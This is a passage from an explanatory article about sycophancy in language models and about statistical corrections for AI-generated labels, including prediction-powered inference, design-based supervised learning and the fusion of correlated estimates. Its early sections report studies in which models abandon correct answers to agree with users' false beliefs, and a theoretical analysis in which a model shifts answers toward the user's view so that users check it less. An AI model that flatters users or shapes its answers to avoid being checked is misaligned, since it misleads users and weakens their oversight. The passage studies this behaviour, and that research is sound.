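The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 for a neutral question and 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for an endorsed claim. A user who starts at 50% should move to 82% for the neutral question but only to 60% for the endorsed claim.

The model's disagreement keeps most of its weight as evidence when the user has endorsed a claim. It divides the odds that the claim is true by 8 (0.8 / 0.1) after a neutral question and by 4 (0.4 / 0.1) after an endorsement. An endorsement probably also makes the model agree with more true claims. If its rate of agreement with true claims rises from 90% to 97%, disagreement after an endorsement divides the odds by about 13, more than after a neutral question. Users should therefore pay close attention when a model that usually defers to them says they are wrong.

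A user's endorsement can be useful evidence if the user knows something about the subject. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate a reasonable response to that evidence from deference. It compares a model's probability when nobody gives an opinion, when an unnamed third party gives one, and when the user gives the same one. It counts as sycophancy only the extra change that occurs when the opinion is the user's.

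Even a model that shifts toward the user's stated view no more than it should can mislead a user who forgets that the answer already includes their opinion. Suppose the user's evidence supports odds of 2 to 1, and the model's independent evidence multiplies those odds by 4.5. If the user states their view and the model combines the two properly, it reports odds of 9 to 1. A user who treats that answer as a second opinion and combines it with their own 2 to 1 counts their evidence twice and gets 18 to 1.

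Repeated agreement has the same problem as repeated gradings. Three agreeing replies might seem to multiply the odds by 4.5³, or 91, but if the model agreed because of the user's endorsement, the second and third replies add almost nothing. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly except for assuming the chatbot is impartial. Such a user can become almost certain of something false. The chatbot doesn't have to invent anything to mislead the user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), it supplies examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

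### How large the lean is

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Claiming to be a beginner or an expert made at most 4.4 points of difference for any model.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, separated helpful changes of answer from harmful ones. They asked 14 open-weight models roughly 42,000 factual questions, first alone and then with a right or wrong opinion from the user. Averaged over nine topics, the models abandoned 19.5% of their correct answers when the user's opinion was wrong and corrected 52.8% of their wrong answers when it was right. Larger models kept more of their correct answers, but they were no better at fixing their own mistakes when the user was also wrong.

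These results allow a rough estimate of a likelihood ratio. The models were right 57% of the time when asked neutrally. Combined with the average rates of change, this suggests that they gave the user's answer about 77% of the time when the user was right and at most 50% of the time when the user was wrong. Agreement would then multiply the odds that the user is right by at least 1.5, and by not much more if most of the models' wrong answers matched the user's.

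Now suppose the user doesn't tell the model their answer. If the answer is right, the model gives the same one 57% of the time. If it is wrong, the model agrees only by making the same mistake independently. Assuming one in ten of the model's wrong answers matches the user's, this happens 4.3% of the time, so agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by 13. Popular misconceptions would match more often, but open questions still have a clear advantage over asking a model to confirm an answer.

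Current frontier models differ greatly in how often they adopt a suggestion that contradicts their answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with suggestions that contradicted their first answers. Half the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%.

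Opus 5's answers therefore need less discounting, but it is also slow to accept a good correction. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is mostly a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information, taken too far. In support, they found that models gave way to a user's false belief about as often even when told that only a private grader would see the answer. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept a trustworthy source. A benchmark that measures only how often models give way to users would show these instructions as an improvement.

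### Why one discount doesn't fit every question

A model's lean toward the user's view is itself an input-dependent error, because its size varies with the subject, difficulty and wording of the question. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026, *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*). *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that models give in more often when their original answer was wrong. Agreement is therefore likely to be least trustworthy when the question is hard and the user knows as little about it as the model does.

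Wording has effects that few people would guess. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked each model about both options, so a real preference for one name would cancel out. Ending a statement with "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than ending it with "right?". Part of that gap may come from models reading "maybe" as asking whether a name could be the better one, which is easy to accept for either option.

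Many newer models agreed less often when asked with "right?" than when asked a neutral question. For Claude Fable 5, "right?" lowered agreement by 32 points and "maybe?" raised it by 14. Announcing that the choice was already settled raised agreement by 24 points on average, even though it reveals the same preference as "right?". Parikh suggests these models respond to the form of the request rather than to the user's wish for confirmation. Whatever the reason, someone who learned to discount a model's agreement after "right?" would apply the wrong discount after "maybe?".

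Seo and colleagues found that a wrong opinion lowered accuracy most, from 57% to 28%, when the words "we think" presented it as a joint one. They caution that "we" may lead the model to play along with a scenario instead of answering the question. Among opinions credited to outside sources, those credited to another AI had the least effect.

The lean could also depend on how surprising the honest answer would be. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyses a model whose users check answers more often when the answers surprise them. Moving an answer slightly towards what the user already believes avoids some checks and loses very little accuracy, so it is the best strategy wherever the chance of a check rises steeply with surprise. In one example, the model moves its answer towards the user's view in about 85% of cases, but in the most surprising cases it exaggerates the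 difference from that view. A user who adjusted every answer away from their own view by the same amount would make those exaggerated answers worse. This result is theoretical, and the pattern changes with how users decide what to check.

### Neutral and mirrored questions

A user can remove the influence quantity, rather than correct for it, by asking a neutral question. For example, the user can ask which terms of a contract favour which side instead of writing "I think this contract is fair, do you agree?" *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared questions with statements in controlled experiments. According to Parikh's summary, the study found that sycophancy was lowest for questions, higher for statements and highest for expressions of conviction.

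In a dispute, the user can also hide which side they are on. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares telling the model to ignore the user's role with labeling both parties with letters. The second method doesn't require the model to ignore something it has read. It can still fail if the user's account is slanted, because changing the names doesn't remove the slant.

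Some questions are hard to ask neutrally, because the user's view is obvious from the context. The user can then ask mirrored questions, endorsing the claim in one conversation and its opposite in another. Take the model that agrees with endorsed claims 90% of the time if they are true and 60% if they are false, and assume that its two answers are independent:

| Answers to the two endorsements | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
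| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the claim both times | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Agrees with the user both times | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Disagrees with the user both times | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Rejects the claim both times | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1/6 |

In 42% of cases the model keeps the same position, and its answer is better evidence than a reply to a single neutral question. In the other 58%, the user learns not to rely on the model's agreement, but learns nothing about the claim. Real answers are unlikely to be independent, so a ratio of 6 is optimistic.

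Mirrored questions also stop users from mistaking an opinion for flattery. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, put both sides of 25 topics to Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, which looks sycophantic, but it usually rejected the reverse, which suggests an opinion. On seven other topics, such as cats versus dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took an average of 93% of the time. It agreed with clearly false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time.

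Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn the comparison into a score:

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when nudged towards yes / share when nudged towards no)

A score of 0 means the nudge had no effect, and 0.3 means it doubled the share of "yes" answers. On moral disputes from Reddit, the scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 1.3 times as many "yes" answers) to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (about 3.3 times as many).

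On debate questions, telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama 4 Scout worse. Showing them ten worked examples reduced most sycophancy scores to nearly zero. Each example considered what the answer would be if the user had assumed the opposite. For Claude Opus 4.6, the score for the most confident nudges fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned against the user, and the examples made it lean further, so a remedy that works for one model can increase bias in another.

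A model's stated confidence can also be better calibrated when the answer appears to come from the user. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models possible answers to exam questions, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in their "own" answers, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. A user can do this by pasting the answer into a new conversation without saying they believe it.

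### Whether people learn the discount from experience

Few users will calculate likelihood ratios, but they might learn through practice how much to discount an answer. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer for which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, then judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. Participants found out immediately whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

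The AI was right half the time in every condition, but its confidence related to its accuracy in different ways. In the standard condition, the best strategy was to trust the AI when it reported more than 50% confidence. The overconfident AI reported higher confidence throughout, which moved the best cut-off to 75%, and the underconfident AI reported lower confidence, which moved it to 25%. The reversed AI was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

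| Condition | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, and by the end they did as well as people with the standard AI. At first, they trusted the overconfident AI in 62% of the trials in which it was wrong, but by the end they did so in only 19%. Many people did not learn to correct for reversed confidence scores. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that condition were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. A model that Li and Steyvers fitted to the judgments suggests that these people had come to ignore the confidence score instead of reversing it.

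The two distortions that people undid were the easiest kind to undo. Each participant faced one fixed shift, which kept the AI's answers in the right order of confidence, so moving a single threshold was enough. The signal was also unusually clear: a perfect observer could have been right 97% of the time. The experiment did not test an AI that was overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. People who learned one threshold from mixed feedback on such an AI would probably learn a compromise that was wrong for both kinds of question.

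It is probably even harder to learn from experience how much to discount an answer for sycophancy. Someone who asks whether to take a job may wait years for feedback, and will never see how the alternative would have turned out. Users also have little reason to check an answer that agrees with them. Some do notice the pattern and change how they ask. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who now asks open questions that don't hint at the preferred answer, and so no longer needs to know how much to discount the reply.

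## Correcting averages and regressions built on AI labels

Researchers often need a total or a comparison rather than individual labels. A political scientist might have an AI model label 10,000 news reports as positive or negative about the government, then compare two broadcasters. Experts can check a few hundred of the reports to estimate the combined effect of the errors, which is enough to correct the comparison without identifying every wrong label.

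### How accurate labels can give a false finding

Suppose the researcher uses the AI labels as the outcome in a linear regression on a variable Z, such as the broadcaster. Each label is the true value plus an error, so the slope is

Cov(Z, label) / Var(Z) = Cov(Z, true value) / Var(Z) + Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z)

The first term on the right is the slope the researcher wants, and the second is the shift the errors cause. The shift depends on whether the errors vary with Z, so the researcher can't infer it from the average error.

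Suppose two groups of equal size, coded Z = 0 and Z = 1, have labels whose errors average −δ/2 and +δ/2. The average error overall is zero, but the slope from regressing the labels on Z is off by δ, because the covariance between Z and the error is ½ × δ/2 = δ/4 and the variance of Z is 1/4.

Even if a model labels 94% of documents correctly, its errors can shift the estimated gap between two groups of equal size by up to 12 percentage points. This happens when 6% of one group are false positives and 6% of the other are false negatives. If one group makes up only a tenth of the documents and contains all the errors, the shift can reach 60 points.

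Suppose a school randomly assigns half its students to a writing course and marks everyone with the invented essay grader. Of the students who take the course, 80% write long essays, compared with 30% of the others. The grader's 6-point bonus for length therefore adds (0.8 − 0.3) × 6 = 3 points to the apparent effect of the course, and its squeezed scale multiplies the true effect by 0.7. A course with no effect would seem to raise scores by 3 points, while the estimate for a course that raises true scores by 10 points would be 0.7 × 10 + 3 = 10, which is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel.

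When AI labels are also used as an explanatory variable, random labeling errors bias the estimated slope toward zero, as classical measurement error does. Errors that vary with the outcome can bias it in either direction.

### What happens when researchers swap the model

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug study with 10,000 patients in which treatment raised the log odds of a side effect by 1. Three imaginary labellers read the patients' records.

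| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect: 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate labellers produced worse estimates, which erred in opposite directions. But the third labeller's estimate was only slightly further from the truth than the first's, and the ranking depends on the error rates that Yang and Wang chose.

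They also reanalysed two published studies, using eight open-weight models for each. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US elementary schools. The programme's effect on social studies essays was 0.44 with scores from human raters, but ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B) with AI scores.

Random disagreement would produce some of this shrinkage, because researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations of the score, which random errors increase. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones. If its errors were unrelated to the programme, the effect would shrink from 0.44 to about 0.29, which is lower than the 0.35 it gave. GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with the human raters, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave a smaller effect than Gemma. Random disagreement therefore can't explain all the differences between models.

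The second study concerned Russian state television. In the original analysis, which used crowdsourced labels, reports were about 24 percentage points more likely to attribute good economic news to Russian officials than bad news. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but those from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite one. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments. With that much disagreement, the models may have applied different definitions of "attributed to officials", and a more precise definition might help more than a better model.

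The researchers could not have detected the problem from test scores, because models with similar scores can still disagree. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, models with more than 60% accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. Yang and Wang recommend repeating an analysis with several models, which would have exposed the problem in the Russian study. In the literacy trial, however, all eight models gave a smaller effect than the human raters did, so the range of AI results would have excluded the original estimate.

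### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates, Fannjiang, Jordan and Zrnic proposed in 2023, uses a small set of expert labels to correct a large set of AI labels. For an average, it works like this:

1. An AI model labels all 10,000 documents and calls 40% of them positive.
2. The researcher draws 400 documents at random, and experts label them without seeing the AI labels.
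3. On those 400, the model says 41% and the experts say 35%, so the model is 6 points too high.
4. The researcher subtracts 6 points from 40% and reports 34%.

The result is lower than the experts' own 35% because the AI labels suggest that the random draw contained slightly too many positive documents.

The margin of error depends on how often the experts and the model differ. If they differ on 10% of documents, the difference between the two labels has a variance of 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The squared standard error is then

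0.0964 / 400 + (0.4 × 0.6) / 10,000

which gives a 95% margin of about ±3.2 points. The experts' 400 labels alone would give ±4.7, and they would have to label about 860 documents to match the combined method. Adding AI labels has little further benefit. Even with unlimited AI labels, the margin would still be ±3.0, because the 400 expert labels limit how well anyone knows the bias.

A simpler method, which *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes in its comparison, is to replace AI labels with expert labels where they exist and keep the rest. Here it would lower the estimate only from 40% to 39.8%, because the errors in the other 9,600 documents remain.

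A poor labeller can make PPI less precise than using the expert labels alone. If the experts and the model differed on 30% of documents, the margin would be ±5.4. Later versions therefore multiply the AI labels by a weight, both in the full set and in the checked sample. A weight of 0 leaves only the expert labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Here, a weight of about one third would reduce the margin to ±4.4. Researchers can also keep the model's probability for each label instead of only its top choice. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can materially change the precision of a corrected regression.

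For a linear regression, the researcher estimates the slope from all the AI labels, then regresses the model's errors on Z in the checked sample and subtracts that second slope. This is an estimate of Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z), the shift derived above. Suppose the 10,000 documents come from two broadcasters with 5,000 each, and experts check 200 from each:

| | Broadcaster A | Broadcaster B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
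| AI labels, all documents | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| AI labels, checked documents | 47% | 35% | 12 points |
| Expert labels, checked documents | 35% | 35% | 0 points |

The AI labels agreed with the experts 90% of the time, but on their own they give a false gap of 12 points with a margin of only ±1.9. The corrected gap is 12 − 12 = 0. If the AI labels differ from the expert labels on 14% of A's checked documents and 6% of B's, the corrected gap has a margin of ±6.3, compared with ±9.3 for the expert labels alone.

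For other regressions, such as logistic regression, PPI corrects the equations that determine the coefficients. It uses the checked sample to estimate how much those equations change when expert labels replace AI labels.

The same correction works when AI models stand in for people in surveys and experiments. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that a model whose answers have been shown to resemble people's may still be systematically biased in the next study. In a test they cite on 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Researchers can correct such errors in the study at hand by combining the simulated answers with a human sample.

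### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei proposed in 2023, lets the researcher check some kinds of document more often than others:

1. The researcher gives every document a probability π of going to the experts. It can depend on the AI label and anything else on record, but it must be above zero.
2. The researcher draws documents with those probabilities, and experts label them.
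3. The researcher splits the documents into several groups. For each group, a statistical model learns from the expert labels in the other groups to predict the expert label. Call its prediction *g*.
4. Every document gets a pseudo-label, *g* + (*r* / π) × (expert label − *g*), where *r* is 1 if experts checked the document and 0 if they didn't.
5. The researcher runs the regression on the pseudo-labels.

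Suppose a document is truly negative (0), its prediction is 0.8, and it has a 4% chance of being checked by an expert. If it isn't checked, its pseudo-label is 0.8. If it is, the prediction error is multiplied by 25 (1/0.04), and the pseudo-label is 0.8 + 25 × (0 − 0.8) = −19.2. Both figures are far from the true label, but their average over the random draw is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × (−19.2) = 0. This average equals the true label whatever the prediction, so a bad prediction rule widens the margin of error without biasing the result.

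When the labels serve as an explanatory variable, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) applies the same correction to the regression's equations instead of to the labels.

### Why the checked documents need a random draw

Both methods assume that the errors in the checked documents represent the errors in the rest. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 documents are easy and 2,000 are hard. The model's share of positives is 2.5 points too high on the easy ones and 20 points too high on the hard ones, which makes it 6 points too high overall. If experts check 200 of each and the researcher averages the errors across all 400, the estimated bias is 11.25 points, and the corrected share is about 29% instead of 34%.

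Reweighting fixes this because the researcher knows the selection probabilities, just as it does when the mix of cases changes. An easy document had a 2.5% chance of selection and a hard one 10%, so each easy document should count four times as much as each hard one. If the experts had skipped the hard documents, reweighting couldn't have helped, and the corrected figure would have been 37.5%.

Documents that users complained about, or that experts had already labelled, were selected with unknown probabilities. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from online platforms. If a model makes more mistakes on posts that many people see, error rates measured on a convenient set of posts will be wrong for estimating the share of views that go to harmful content.

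Unequal sampling probabilities are especially useful for rare categories. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, a model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will overstate the share of violations by 90%. A simple random sample of 400 posts has only a one-in-three chance of including any violations. With DSL, the researcher can send experts many of the flagged posts and a smaller share of the unflagged ones.

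Expert labels may also be wrong, and the correction then inherits their bias. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address this with a second random draw. Two people label each document in the checked sample, and a senior expert settles the labels for a random subset. A document has a high probability of being selected when the two people disagree and a lower one when they agree. The probability for agreements can't be zero, because two people can make the same mistake. The first correction adjusts the two people's labels to match the senior expert's, and the second adjusts the AI labels. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this lowered the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the settled labels, provided the first two labels contained useful information. The method treats the senior expert's decision as correct,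 so it can't detect that person's bias.

### Which method comes closer in practice

The mathematical guarantees of PPI and DSL hold exactly only for large samples. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four sets of texts.

| Texts | Number | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 11,914 | Positive or negative |
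| British newspaper articles | 10,000 | *The Guardian* or *The Sun* |
| Online biographies | 10,000 | Male or female |
| German tweets | up to 5,676 | Offensive or not |

Four models, all old by now, labelled the texts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3, Phi-4 and BERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on the expert labels. The researchers ran logistic regressions of the label on four features, such as text length, and treated the coefficients from a full set of expert labels as the truth. They then measured how close each method came to those coefficients with fewer expert labels, repeating every test 250 times.

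Averaged over all texts and models, PPI's estimates were always closer to the truth than estimates from the expert labels alone, and DSL's were closer than PPI's at almost every sample size. DSL did worse than the expert labels alone only when experts had labelled nearly everything. Both methods also did better than the expert labels alone in tests with 200, 1,000 and 5,000 expert labels, and they tended to improve as the researchers added more AI-labelled documents. With fewer than 200 expert labels, the corrections became unstable.

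On the newspaper articles, however, DSL did worse than both alternatives at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ruled out some technical causes and found nothing obvious in the data that would have warned a researcher. They suspect DSL's weights can make it unstable. With only four sets of texts, it is hard to know how common such failures are. A researcher who prefers predictable results has a reason to choose PPI, and should do so before seeing the estimates.

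### Doing without expert labels

Expert labels are expensive, so several methods use agreement between AI labels instead. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that agreement can't determine the true share of positives without further assumptions. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, any pattern of labels could be unrelated to the truth, so the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models are used.

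Minimum accuracy figures narrow the range. If a model labels a share *w* of documents positive, catches at least a share *a* of the true positives and correctly rejects at least a share *b* of the true negatives, then

(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ true share ≤ *w* / *a*

With *w* = 40% and both minimums at 85%, the true share lies between 29% and 47%. With both at 95%, it lies between 37% and 42%. These bounds hold even if all the models make the same mistakes. But the minimums need a source, usually expert labels on similar documents.

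Egami and Shin combine three or more imperfect labellers into a single estimate by assuming that the labellers' errors are independent given the true label and the recorded features of the document. Three yes/no labellers can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent equations. Under the assumption, these equations have seven unknowns: the share of documents whose true label is positive, plus a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate for each labeller. The researcher can solve for all seven if at least one labeller is known to be better than chance.

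The researcher then turns each label into a number that is right on average:

(label − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For a labeller with rates of 90% and 20%, a "yes" becomes 1.14 and a "no" becomes −0.29. The teacher used the same kind of inversion on the essay grader's readings. Egami and Shin combine these numbers across labellers so that small mistakes in the estimated rates largely cancel.

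The method works well when its assumption holds. In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, the errors were independent by design. With three labellers, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for intervals based on a majority vote. Even with 15 labellers, the majority-vote intervals contained it only 53.8% of the time.

Egami and Shin also tried it on real AI labels of 1,412 online complaints in China, to estimate how accusing local officials of wrongdoing affected whether a complaint was reported to higher authorities. With expert labels for every complaint, the coefficient was −1.04.

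| Method | Estimate | 95% intervals that contained −1.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI model's labels, uncorrected | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Three AI models, no expert labels | −0.84 | 86% |
| DSL with 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The three-model method did much better than the uncorrected labels, but its intervals missed the true value nearly three times as often as they should have. A likely reason is that the models made some of the same errors.

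Shared errors can defeat the method. In an extreme case, suppose 34% of documents are truly positive, and another 6% are ironic documents that all three models mislabel as positive. If the models make no other mistakes, they agree on every document, and a researcher using the method would conclude that all three are perfect and that 40% of documents are positive. With a fourth labeller, the researcher can test the independence assumption, because there are then 15 facts and only nine unknowns. But the assumption would still pass if the fourth labeller were a model that made the same mistakes. Egami and Shin recommend using different families of models, adding human labellers who can't see the AI labels, and recording features such as difficulty that might cause shared errors, but none of these steps guarantees independence.

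Repeated answers from one model are even less likely to have independent errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tests a statistical model that allows for correlation between such answers. In simulations where 30% of items were truly positive, the statistical model overestimated that share by 21 points when the AI labels were only weakly related to the truth, and by 30 points when they were wrong more often than right. The confidence intervals from prediction-powered inference (PPI) contained the true share 94% to 95% of the time in every setting.

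Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, need only one AI model. Their method is for AI scores that serve as an explanatory variable. The researcher splits the documents at random into two halves and pairs each document in the first half with the most similar one in the second. The slope is then

Cov(partner's score, outcome) / Cov(partner's score, own score)

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the scores are correlated only because the documents' true values are similar, so the correction removes the random error that flattens an ordinary slope. In a simulation with 20,000 documents and a true slope of −2, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.68 to 0.17. When all documents shared the same disturbance, it reduced the error only from 1.01 to 0.92.

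Canen and Enamorado's method assumes that the model's errors average zero for any given text. A model that misreads irony in the same way every time violates this assumption, and its mistakes stay in the result. Canen and Enamorado accept that they are estimating the relationship with the model's own average score, so their method corrects random error but not error that depends on the input. When they applied it to more than 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments, the estimated link between topics associated with women and weaker applause became 38% stronger. Removing random error would strengthen the link, but without reference values nobody can tell whether the new figure is closer to the truth.

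A few expert labels can reveal errors that go unnoticed when the models agree. In the irony example, 50 randomly chosen documents have a 95% chance of including at least one that all three models mislabeled. Egami and Shin recommend collecting even a small expert sample when there is serious doubt that the models' errors are independent. The researcher can then apply the DSL correction to the three-model estimate, which makes the result valid even if the models share errors.

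## Combining instruments that err together

Someone without expert labels may hope that combining several instruments will make their errors cancel out. A teacher could average the scores of nine AI graders, or a lawyer could ask fifteen models the same question and take the majority answer. How much this helps depends on the error correlation, which is the degree to which the instruments err on the same cases and in the same direction.

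### The effective number of sources

Suppose *k* graders each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

[*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²] / *k*² = σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

The average of *n* independent graders would have an error variance of σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

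*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which concentrates on jointly normal errors. As *k* grows, *n* approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 sources | 9 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4 |
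| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The ceiling exists because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between graders. The part they share remains, just as the uncertainty in a correction remains when one teacher grades the same essay 25 times.

The formula needs the correlation between errors, not between opinions. Two perfect experts, for example, would agree completely but have no errors to correlate. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Some of that agreement was presumably correct, since they all worked from the same informative figures.

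When errors depend on the input, their correlation also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose ten graders are accurate except that they all give long essays 6 extra points and make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. In a class where half the essays are long, the bonus adds a shared variance of 6² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9. The correlation between two graders' errors is then 9 / (9 + 25) = 0.26, and the ten graders are equivalent to about three independent ones. If every essay is long, the correlation falls to zero, because it doesn't reflect an error that is the same in every case. The formula then gives ten effective sources, although their average is still 6 points too high. Correcting each score for length before averaging fixes both problems, except that all ten scores share any mistake in the correction.

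### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

Engineers who combine sensors often don't know how strongly the sensors' errors are correlated. Two drones may each estimate a vehicle's position and exchange their estimates by radio. If the first drone's estimate already includes data from the second, combining the two estimates counts those data twice. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a filter combines an estimate with a copy of that estimate. Treating the two as independent halves the stated variance, even though the copy adds no information.

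The usual rule for combining independent estimates adds their precisions, which are the inverses of their variances. For two estimates that each have a variance of 1, this gives a combined variance of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. But if their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of (1 + ρ) / 2, which is 0.8 when ρ is 0.6. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* that assuming any particular correlation can also understate the error, so a cautious rule has to cover every possible value.

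Covariance intersection is such a rule. It gives the two precisions weights that add up to 1:

1 / combined variance = ω / variance₁ + (1 − ω) / variance₂

The user chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that minimizes the combined variance. Graf (2026) notes in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that combining two estimates that each have a variance of 1 then still gives a variance of 1, because the second might be a copy of the first. If one estimate has a variance of 1 and the other 4, the best choice is ω = 1, which uses only the better estimate.

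For a single number, covariance intersection therefore never improves on the best source, but it can help when the estimate has several parts. Suppose one sensor measures a car's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 4, and another sensor does the reverse. With ω = 0.5, the combined variance is 1 / (0.5 / 1 + 0.5 / 4) = 1.6 in each direction. The total variance is then 3.2, compared with 5 for either sensor alone. Assuming independence would give 0.8 in each direction, or 1.6 in total.

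Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) prove in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* that no other linear rule does better than covariance intersection at combining two unbiased estimates if the rule must never understate the error. But if both sensors are biased, reading 3 units too high, and their stated variances cover only random error, covariance intersection gives an answer that is also 3 units too high and a variance that doesn't reflect the bias. The combined variance accounts for the bias only if the stated variances are large enough to include it.

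Assuming that all of the error might be shared is often too pessimistic, because electrical noise in one sensor is independent of noise in another. Split covariance intersection divides each estimate's error into a part that may be correlated, with variance *c*, and a part known to be independent, with variance *d*. If two estimates have the same *c* and *d*, their combined variance is *c* + *d* / 2. With *c* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.4, the result is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if all of the error were known to be independent and 1 if all of it might be shared. Cros and colleagues extend the method to errors known to be shared, such as the effect of a target's unpredictable movements on every sensor that tracks it.

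Engineers can often get the split from the design of the sensors. Users of AI models have no such design to consult, so they need to measure the models' errors on the same cases.

### Estimating a bias as an extra unknown

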